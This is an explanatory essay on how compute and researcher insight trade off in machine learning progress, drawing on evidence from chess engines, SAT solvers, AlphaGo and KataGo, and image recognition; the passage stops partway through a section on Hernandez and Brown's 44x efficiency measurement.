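# Compute and researcher insight in machine learning progress: the historical evidence

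## What it means to trade compute for insight

In machine learning, programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. These programs have improved for two broad reasons. Developers have trained them with far more computing power, and researchers have found better methods and data. Compute is the amount of calculation used, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Insight, which is harder to count, can be a new design for a neural network (the layered mathematical function at the core of most modern systems), a cleaner set of training texts, or a good guess about which of ten experiments is worth running.

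Machine learning researchers have long argued about how far compute and insight can substitute for each other. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", for example, is that general methods using ever more compute eventually beat methods built on human expertise. The question now has practical importance because AI companies have begun to use AI systems as researchers, and the supply of that labor can grow much faster than the supply of chips.

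### Three uses of compute

People who disagree about compute are often talking about different kinds of it. Training compute is used for the run that produces a given model, while experiment compute is used to test ideas outside that run. Some compute is now also used to run AI systems that write the code, launch the tests and read the results. Economists usually call this third kind inference compute, where inference means using a model after it has been trained.

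The figure people quote as the cost of training a model covers only the final training run, which leaves out most of what the developer spent on developing the model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6 percent of the company's spending on research compute in 2024, roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. The rest of the spending covers experiments, but also generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending, because failed jobs and waiting between runs leave chips idle more often than in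 a final run.

Running AI researchers was a negligible use of compute until recently. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, but its final level is unknown. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no public data on what any laboratory spends on running AI researchers. They put the split of research budgets among people, experiments and AI labor high on their list of figures that companies should publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. An older forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*,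 projects that a leading company that automates its research would give 35 percent of its compute to experiments and only 5 to 10 percent to running the AI researchers.

Confusing the three uses of compute leads to wrong conclusions. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models automated research mathematically with a stock of compute that never grows, where "compute" means only the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli warns that the model therefore cannot be used to determine whether a shortage of training or experiment compute would hold research back. A reader who missed that restriction could mistake a result about AI labor for one about experiments.

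### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers need a common unit to compare insight with compute, and test scores make a poor one. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) pointed out that a rise in accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is much more impressive than a rise from 89 to 94 percent, although both are five points. The first removes nearly every remaining error, while the second removes fewer than half. Hernandez and Brown proposed holding the score fixed and measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it.

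The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same score, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 4x.

Few developers would use the new method only to reduce compute. Suppose this developer adopts it and also triples its training compute, from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the resulting model with the old method would have taken four times that amount, or 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 12 times the original compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain. In this example it rises 12x, with 3x coming from chips and 4x from software progress. Software progress is any improvement in algorithms or data that lets a model reach the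 same performance with less training compute.

Researchers can also measure an improvement by how much more training compute would have the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, started from a model trained with compute *C*, added an improvement, and recorded the new score. They then estimated the compute *C′* that a model without the improvement would need to reach that score. The gain is *C′/C*. They applied this method to techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator or a search engine, and estimated gains above 5x for most of them.

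The two procedures agree only if the gain is the same at every size of training run, and it often isn't. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function *f(C)*: the new method with compute *C/f(C)* matches the old method with compute *C*. A single multiplier such as 4x is the value of that function at one scale. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their gain changes, and usually grows, as training compute grows. If the gain in the worked example had reached 5x by the time the developer tripled its budget, effective compute would have risen 15x, and part of the apparent new insight would have resulted from buying more chips.

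A multiplier also applies only to the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using human ratings, at more than 3,900x for following instructions. They found no gain on many other language tests, so multiplying a whole compute budget by 3,900 would be badly misleading.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, causes a different problem. An essay on software progress from the research group Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. This looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The developer also can't apply the gain to a larger compute budget, as in the example above, because imitation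 gives no access to capabilities beyond those of the model being copied.

### The training trade and the research trade

The discussion so far has covered only the training trade, in which a better method replaces some of the compute used to train a model. The compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute the method replaces. In the research trade, which happens earlier, while people are still looking for the method, better thinking replaces experiments. A researcher with a sound theory, or just good taste, skips experiments that would have failed.

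The compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute a method saves when it is used, but leaves out the compute used to find it. Suppose a researcher at one company derives a method that cuts the compute needed for a training run to a quarter, and confirms it with a single small test. A rival finds the same method by trying 200 variants, each with 2 percent of the compute of a full training run, so its search uses as much compute as four full runs. Both companies can truthfully report a gain of 4x, although the first found the method almost entirely by reasoning and the rival found it mostly through experiments. Because the method saves three quarters of a full run each time, the rival has to use it in six runs of that size before it has saved more compute than the search used.

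So a long list of large gains, however well measured, shows only that the training trade is real. The list would look the same if every gain on it had come from an enormous and mostly fruitless program of testing. Evidence on the research trade has to show what happens to the rate of discovery when the quality or quantity of research labor changes and experiment compute stays fixed. Economists summarize this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first attempt to estimate it for leading AI companies and got opposite results from two models. Labor readily replaces experiment compute in one model but hardly replaces it at all in the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

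That split depends on whether small tests are informative about large-scale results. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Small tests can also miss good ideas. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback, or training models to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2 (2019), though both later became very important. If such cases are typical, insight can't replace large-scale tests. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones with some success. More research labor might improve those extrapolations, or shift work toward approaches that need less compute.

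A more efficient training method lets a company run more experiments only if each informative experiment then needs less compute. If a method cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance to a quarter, the same chips can run four times as many experiments at that level. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies partly on this effect to argue that fixed compute need not stop rapid progress. But an experiment may be informative only if it uses a fixed share, say 1 percent, of the compute used in the newest training run. If that run still uses as much compute as before, the company can run only as many experiments as it could before the improvement. Chan and colleagues accept this logic and say the evidence is mixed on which case holds.

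### Why the history is hard to read

It is hard to tell from past progress how far compute can substitute for researcher insight, because the relevant quantities all grew at once. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues set the growth of software efficiency, staff and experiment compute at about threefold a year each. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

A simple formula shows why that is so damaging. Suppose each year's gain in efficiency equals the growth in research labor raised to a power *a*, times the growth in experiment compute raised to a power *b*. With both inputs and efficiency tripling each year, 3ᵃ × 3ᵇ = 3, so *a* and *b* add up to 1. Any split between them fits the record perfectly, even one that attributes all the gain to labor or all of it to compute. But the split matters if compute stops growing while labor keeps tripling. Efficiency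 would still triple every year if labor accounted for all the gain, grow about 1.7x a year if the two contributed equally, and stop growing if compute accounted for all of it. Real research is messier than this formula, but the historical record is still consistent with very different forecasts.

The problem persists even inside the companies with the best data. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as its coding agents became more widely used. It also says that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the record was due to the agents.

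Growth in training compute also makes these estimates harder to interpret, because some methods show their full value only in large runs. Estimates that credit all measured software progress to research effort therefore make research look more productive than it was. Chan and colleagues expect this to inflate the usual estimates of returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. They also list errors that make the estimates too low, such as leaving out improvements that developers make after the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute. That would be expensive. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, or with twice the compute, would be cheaper but would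 give much weaker evidence.

The historical record is also selective, because textbooks describe the ideas that worked, while the abandoned ones, which also used up experiment compute, mostly go unrecorded. The choice of what to measure also biases the evidence. In 2013 Katja Grace compared progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other problems, and found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Hernandez and Brown report that Grace advised readers to treat these figures as optimistic, because people notice the problems that are improving fast, and because problems with good measures of progress are likely to improve faster than others.

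### Why automated research raises the stakes

For most of this history, labor and compute both kept growing, so the split between them mattered mainly for assigning credit. Automated research could multiply labor many times over while experiment compute barely grew, because chip factories and data centers take years to build. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. At about 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day of work, that is equivalent to some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands whom leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts at research and cost about as much to run as today's. AI might then improve very quickly on existing chips if thinking can replace experiments. Otherwise, most of those 20 million researchers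 would be waiting for compute to run their experiments.

The fast version of that future is called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Better AI systems do more and better research, which produces even better systems. This acceleration continues as long as each round of improvements adds more research capacity than the next, harder round requires.

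## Chess and Go: when search and learning beat expert knowledge

Board games offer one of the longest records of compute and insight substituting for each other. Game results measure a program's strength fairly objectively, and many old programs still run, so researchers can run an old program on a new machine or slow a new program down. Chess and Go are also the best-known evidence for the bitter lesson, from an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

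### What the bitter lesson claims

Sutton (2019) observes in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years, AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. According to Sutton, this always helps in the short term, but in the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress. He observes that the breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses far more compute, through search (trying out many possible continuations before choosing one) or learning.

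The explanation is the falling price of compute. A researcher whose computer never gets faster can improve a program mainly by knowing more about the problem, so within a single project, adding expert knowledge looks like the best use of time. But over a slightly longer period, compute becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that can't. Sutton accepts that knowledge and compute could in principle work together, but in practice researchers who work on one have less time for the other, and programs full of expert knowledge tend to be complicated in ways that make them hard to scale up.

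Besides chess and Go, the essay cites speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, general architectures replaced hand-designed detectors. They later did the same in parts of biology.

Sutton's claim is about which kind of insight lasts. He doesn't say that algorithms hardly matter, though people sometimes read him that way. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and Sutton doesn't estimate how much progress came from better programs and how much from faster machines.

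The claim in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" would be weaker if programs built around expert knowledge stayed ahead in some field while the available compute grew a thousandfold, or if expert knowledge added as much to very large general systems as it does to small ones. The essay doesn't say how long "the long run" is, so a defender can always reply that compute hasn't grown enough yet. Sutton also chose the four fields after their outcomes were known.

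### Chess on old and new computers

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under standard tournament time limits (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in chess AI*). Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 main processors and 480 chips designed only for chess, and its strength came mostly from searching very deeply. According to Sutton, this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game. The winning method was fairly general, although it relied on specialized hardware.

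Chess players and programs are rated on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 percent of the available game points, and a player rated 400 points above can expect about 91 percent. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and attributed roughly half of the gain to hardware.

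Grace calls the evidence on hardware very noisy, and estimates of its contribution vary widely. A computer must be about six times as fast to search one move deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had versions of the chess machine Belle play each other at different depths, and each extra level added about 200 rating points up to a rating of 2,000, and less above it. That is about 77 points for each doubling of speed, while chess forums usually put the gain per doubling at 60. But when the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its rating list to better machines in 2008, the average program gained 120 points, and Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 of them to the doubling of processor speed. The rest came from extra processor cores and a newer operating system. If processors double in speed every two years, these figures imply that hardware contributed between 0 and nearly 40 of the 50 points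 gained each year.

A later experiment shows why the estimates vary so much. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, took Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 that was among the strongest of its kind, and made it play against slower and slower copies of itself. Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), gives the rating at each level of compute, measured by the number of positions the program examines before each move:

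| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost by the last fourfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 34 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 536 |

A fourfold change in compute makes a difference of 34 points at the top of the table and 536 at the bottom. How much a hardware doubling helps therefore depends heavily on how much compute the program already has, so a single figure for "points per doubling" can't describe four decades of progress.

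Kasparov's rating was about 2,850, which Stockfish 8 reaches at around 100,000 positions per move. Hippke first estimated that an ordinary PC from 1994 could search that many. The follow-up used measured Stockfish speeds on old processors instead of general speed ratings, and moved the date to 1997. Programs written at the time needed PCs from about 2006 to reach the same level. Better software was therefore equivalent to about nine years of hardware progress, and with a 2016 program IBM could have beaten Kasparov without a supercomputer. The dates are approximate because the conversion from positions per second to calendar years could be off by a factor of a few for the oldest machines.

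Running new software on old machines may understate software progress, because programmers write for the computers they have. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) proposed two matches to measure this effect. The first runs the old program on the hardware of its day and finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. The second runs the new program on new hardware and finds how much compute the old program needs to catch up. Suppose the new program wins the first match with 1 percent of the old compute, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new compute to compete in the second. Then software progress is worth 100x on small machines and 10,000x on large ones, and much of it consists of learning to use bigger computers.

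Hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). In the first attempt, Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, which shows that the gap is enormous but doesn't measure it. In a closer contest, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish.

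Hippke concludes that hardware explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress. This estimate divides the 189 points that Stockfish 3 gained from eight times the compute by the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. It probably overstates hardware's share, because both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware and so measure software alone. Adding the 189 points to each gap puts the hardware share between 23 and 33 percent. Multipliers give a similar answer, since the 8x from hardware is three doublings and the 32x from software is five, so hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings in effective compute. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the balance could differ in longer ones.

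The 32x also includes the effect of a change in how Stockfish judges a position. Earlier versions used a formula written by people, with points for things like extra pieces or a safe king. From version 12, in 2020, Stockfish used a small neural network that had learned to judge positions from examples. Hippke's comparison can't separate the effect of this change from that of the many others made over eight years. But judging positions clearly came to rely on learning where it had relied on expert knowledge, while human engineers still designed most of the search.

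The benefit of learning also grows with compute. Leela Chess Zero, a program that taught itself chess with a large neural network, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium. On modern hardware, neural programs of this type can beat classical ones. As Sutton's account predicts, the method that relies less on human knowledge looks worse until there is enough compute to run it properly.

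Finding ways to reduce the compute used per move took a great deal of experiment compute as well as thought. Hippke notes that chess developers test changes by playing large numbers of very fast games, because thousands of long ones would take too long. Chess suits this sort of research unusually well, since each test takes little compute, the result is unambiguous, and a change that helps in a 30-second game has a fair chance of helping in a long one.

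### The SAT time leap

The cleanest comparison of old and new software on old and new machines comes from outside games. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, among other things. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average share solved:

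| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, but Fichte and colleagues say the contest had no clear winner. One of their alternative measures credits a team with every problem that at least one of its three solvers solved, and by that measure the teams tied at 124 problems.

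In the table, starting from old solvers on the old machine, new hardware alone adds 13.7 percentage points and new software alone adds 20.5. Together they add 69.2, about twice the sum of the separate gains. About half of the improvement therefore depends on having both, and crediting software with a fixed percentage of progress requires a convention for dividing this joint gain. The percentage of problems solved is an imperfect scale, because a small speedup can bring many problems of similar difficulty under the 15-minute limit at once, but individual solvers also show that newer software gained more from the new hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and only 76 on the new one, while MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, went from 77 to 195.

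Fichte and colleagues suspect that some modern solvers are closely tuned to modern machines, which would explain why MapleSat19 did so poorly on the Pentium. To keep the comparison fair, they also limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory and excluded solvers that use many processors at once, so the 2019 server could not use most of what made it expensive. In a later article, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) write of the same experiment that "algorithmic progress dominates", a stronger claim than the 2020 results support.

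The key improvement in SAT solving was an insight about search. When older solvers reached a contradiction, they reversed their last choice and often ran into the same contradiction again elsewhere. Solvers since the late 1990s identify which combination of choices caused the contradiction and add a rule that forbids it. This and related ideas made solvers up to a hundred times faster on some industrial problems. The method needs no expert knowledge of chips or software, so it is the kind of insight Sutton favors in his essay.

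### From AlphaGo to KataGo

Computers took longer to master Go than chess. Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades (a stone is the unit of handicap between players), and that hardware was again responsible for about half of the improvement. Each doubling of compute added roughly 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, and less as programs got stronger. Better software could also make a large difference. In a 2008 test, the leading program, MoGo, played as well with 64 simulated continuations per move as the weaker FatMan did with 1,024.

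DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks that had first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games and became stronger. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* lists AlphaGo Zero and an intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, as the first two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Both used more than ten times as much compute as any model before them, so the 2016 AlphaGo must have used less than a tenth as much as either. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training compute had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an independent analysis, estimates that DeepMind used about 6,380 of Google's specialized AI chips (TPUs) for the shorter of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs, which would have cost roughly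 $3 million to rent.

This result took a lot of compute, but it first required an idea about how to use it. The network in AlphaGo Zero predicts which moves in a position are promising and who will win. A search uses these predictions to explore likely continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network does alone. DeepMind trained the network to match the moves the search chose and to predict the winners of games the program played against itself. As the network improved, so did the search, which then gave the network better examples to learn from.

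Before this loop existed, extra compute had limited uses in Go. A program could search longer, with diminishing returns, or study human games until the records ran out. With self-play, a program can use more compute to keep generating new games of a steadily rising standard, so DeepMind's insight made using 10²³ FLOP on a board game worthwhile.

Later insight greatly reduced the compute the method needed. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the approach, trained for about two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs), or 74 GPU-years. KataGo, introduced in Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type. This is 1.4 GPU-years, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 50x. A fair measure of the gain requires programs of similar strength, and these two were close. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both searched the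 same number of continuations. At the GPU's peak speed of about 125 trillion operations a second, KataGo's training run comes to less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, below a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. However, Wu could test KataGo only against ELF and another public program, Leela Zero, and not against AlphaGo Zero itself.

Wu then ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one component to measure what it contributed. Each factor below says how much longer training takes without the component:

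| Component | What it does | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | Searches deeply on some moves and quickly on the rest | 1.37x |
| Forced exploration | Tries unlikely moves, then removes the failed tries from the training examples | 1.25x |
| Global pooling | Gives every part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60x |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to guess the opponent's next move too | 1.30x |
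| Ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who ends up holding each point, and the margin | 1.65x |
| Go-specific features | Supplies facts such as which stones are close to capture | 1.55x |

The first component addresses a conflict between two training needs. Learning to predict the winner requires many games, because each game yields only one result, but those games can be played quickly with little search. Learning to choose moves requires slower, deeper search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's general version of AlphaGo Zero, compromised with about 800 simulated continuations on every move. KataGo at first searched 600 continuations on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the others, and learned to choose moves only from the deeper searches. The ownership target solves a different problem, which is that the result of a game gives little information about where the program went wrong.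 If the program also predicts who will hold each corner, the failed predictions can be identified.

The six factors multiply to about 9.1x, which leaves a further 5.5x of the reported gain unexplained. Wu suspects that the ablations understate the effects, since they lasted two days instead of 19 and several techniques were still becoming more valuable when the runs ended, and also attributes some of the difference to engineering. KataGo's practice of starting with a small network and enlarging it during training may also explain part of the gap, because the early games took much less compute, but no ablation tested this.

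KataGo is an awkward case for a strict reading of the bitter lesson. The last two rows of the table rely on knowledge of Go, and together they account for about 2.6x of the measured 9.1x. Wu concludes that such knowledge is far from obsolete, even though AlphaZero succeeded without it. But 2.6x is a small factor in Sutton's terms. Frontier training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows 2.6x in seven or eight months and the full 50x in less than three years. A hobbyist with a fixed budget doesn't get this growth, which is why the saving mattered so much outside large companies.

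Finding these improvements seems to have taken a modest amount of compute. Wu reports ten ablation runs of about two days each, so if they used as many GPUs as the main run, they took about as much compute as KataGo itself. Doubling KataGo's total to include them still gives under 3 GPU-years, compared with ELF's 74. This is better evidence that research can save compute than most efficiency gains provide, but the total omits Wu's informal tests, and several of the ideas came from other people's programs. DeepMind and Facebook had also already used their own compute to show that the basic method worked. The savings may not carry over to other problems either. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that finishing more long Go games and searching more chess positions may require dividing compute differently.

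KataGo's developers went on to use their efficient training method with a large amount of compute. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later versions had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original. The larger figure is about 41 GPU-years, more than half of what ELF used.

### Replies to Sutton, and the case of language models

Within days of the essay's appearance, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that machine learning still relied on human ingenuity, now applied to designing and training networks. He points out that modern image recognition networks work because people designed them to recognize an object anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn this from scratch would require many times more computation. People also choose the architecture, the training procedure and the data. Bailey (2019), in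 *The Wrong Classroom*, sums up the objection by saying that there was never a case of pure search and learning, because human design choices made the successes possible.

AlphaGo Zero fits this description well. Nobody taught it Go strategy, but people devised the self-play loop and chose a type of network suited to a board. This is consistent with Sutton's essay, which mentions that modern vision networks build in a few general assumptions and recommends that researchers work on "meta-methods" that can discover knowledge for themselves. The remaining disagreement is that Brooks counts every contribution of human thought, while Sutton asks which contributions still help after compute has grown a thousandfold. By Sutton's standard, expertise in Go strategy did badly and ideas about how to search and learn did well. For automated research, the bitter lesson is therefore advice about where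 to direct research labor, not an argument against its value.

Brooks's other main objection was the total cost, including electricity. He argued that training had become too expensive for individuals and most university departments, and that chips were improving more slowly. AlphaGo Zero was too expensive for them to train, but Wu reports that several people later trained KataGo to the level of a strong amateur on a single GPU within days. Despite the slowdown in chip improvement, training compute at the frontier kept growing because companies bought many more chips.

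Large language models are a harder case for the bitter lesson because they learn from human writing. Many people cite Sutton's essay as a reason to make them bigger. When Patel raised this argument in an interview, *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), Sutton answered that language models clearly use massive compute but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Patel replied that a model can start from human text and then learn by trial and error, as models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had done. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always ended up locked into it.

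In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He said they succeeded by scaling with compute, but that the finite supply of human text will eventually hold them back. He also corrected the common misreading of the essay, saying "You need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with compute.

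This answer makes the lesson hard to test on language models. The lesson would count as confirmed if they stay ahead, because they scale with compute, and also if something else overtakes them, because they relied on human knowledge. A fair test would give the same very large amount of compute to two systems, one that starts from human text and one that doesn't. The original AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero came fairly close to such a comparison in Go, although AlphaGo Zero had over ten times the training compute.

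## Image recognition: old ideas, new chips and a 44-fold saving

Image recognition allows more careful comparisons than Go because researchers have scored very different programs on the same public test for more than a decade. The test asks a program to sort pictures from ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, used a decades-old idea that needed fast chips to become practical, though its win is often remembered as a triumph of the chips.

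### What was new in AlexNet

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across a picture, so a detector that has learned to find an edge in one corner can find edges everywhere. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Kunihiko Fukushima proposed an early convolutional network in 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train one to read handwritten digits. Backpropagation works backward from the error in a network's answer and adjusts each connection to reduce it. AlexNet has essentially the same design as the 1989 network, but with 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) instead of about 10,000.

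Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, writes that neural networks still lacked enough data and affordable computation. Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford provided the data by paying online workers to label pictures from the web for ImageNet, which it finished in 2009. Nvidia provided the computation with its graphics chips and CUDA, a 2007 system for programming them to do other work. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, and graphics chips can do many of those multiplications at once.

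In the first two years of the ImageNet contest, the best systems made only marginal gains. Then AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, failed to include the right label among its five guesses for only 15.3 percent of pictures. The runner-up's error rate was more than ten percentage points higher.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues had already trained convolutional networks on graphics chips in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), setting records on three small benchmarks. Later that year, the same laboratory's networks misread 0.56 percent of the signs in a traffic-sign contest. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the laboratory's own Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports that this was half the error rate of human test subjects. According to Hsu, these wins didn't change the field because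 the datasets were too small.

AlexNet's main novelty was therefore its scale and the engineering this required. The network didn't fit in one card's memory, so Krizhevsky wrote software to split it across two. Some of the training techniques were also much newer than the architecture. The most recent was dropout, which Hinton's group introduced the same year. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorize the training pictures.

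Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two $500 graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. Each run took five or six days, and Hsu writes that Krizhevsky kept adjusting the network and retraining it for a year. The two cards could have finished at most 60 to 70 full runs in that time. The project probably used far more compute on experiments than on the final training, but a graduate student could afford it. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, so its 15.3 percent error rate didn't come from a single five-day run.

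### The 1989 network with modern methods

AlexNet combined an old design with new hardware. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of computer vision at Tesla, tried something like the reverse when he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit recognizer and improved it with methods from the following 33 years, keeping the network about the same size. The original took three days to train on a workstation, while the copy took 90 seconds on a laptop.

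The original images are lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same 16-by-16 format. His reproduction got 4.09 percent of the test digits wrong, close to the 5 percent LeCun reported. The four changes to the method in the table are cumulative.

| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 network, rebuilt | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| + modern measure of error during training | 7,291 | 4.38% |
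| + modern rule for adjusting the connections | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| + copies of the images shifted by a pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and a simpler neuron function | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60 percent of the errors, but they needed more compute because the improved network went through the images 80 times instead of 23. In 1989 that would have lengthened a three-day run to almost twelve days. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, say the gain required no additional compute. That isn't quite right, although Karpathy found that longer training improved the original network only a little.

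With the 1989 methods, training on seven times as much data removed a third of the errors. That run also used about 30 times the original training compute, because it made 100 passes over the larger dataset. With modern methods, the extra data removed only a quarter of the remaining errors, from 32 wrong digits to 24. A difference of eight digits is too small to prove much, but it makes sense that the gains from modern methods and more data would overlap. Shifted copies and dropout both keep the network from memorizing a small dataset, and adding more data has the same effect.

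Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. A tiny transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) did worse than the convolutional network of the same size, and several other inventions help mainly in much larger networks. Karpathy concluded that someone who took today's knowledge back to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

The time traveler would also have had the unfair advantage of knowing what to try. Karpathy could test an idea in minutes, and most of the ideas were already standard. A researcher in 1989 would have needed days of computer time to test each one, including those that failed. The experiment is therefore evidence about the trade-off between compute and insight in training a model, but not in the research that produces the ideas.

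### How Hernandez and Brown measured the 44x

Hernandez and Brown asked how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. They set the target at 79.1 percent "top-5" accuracy, meaning that the right label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1 percent of images. For most of the networks, they trained public re-implementations on ImageNet and recorded how many passes through the dataset each needed to reach the target.

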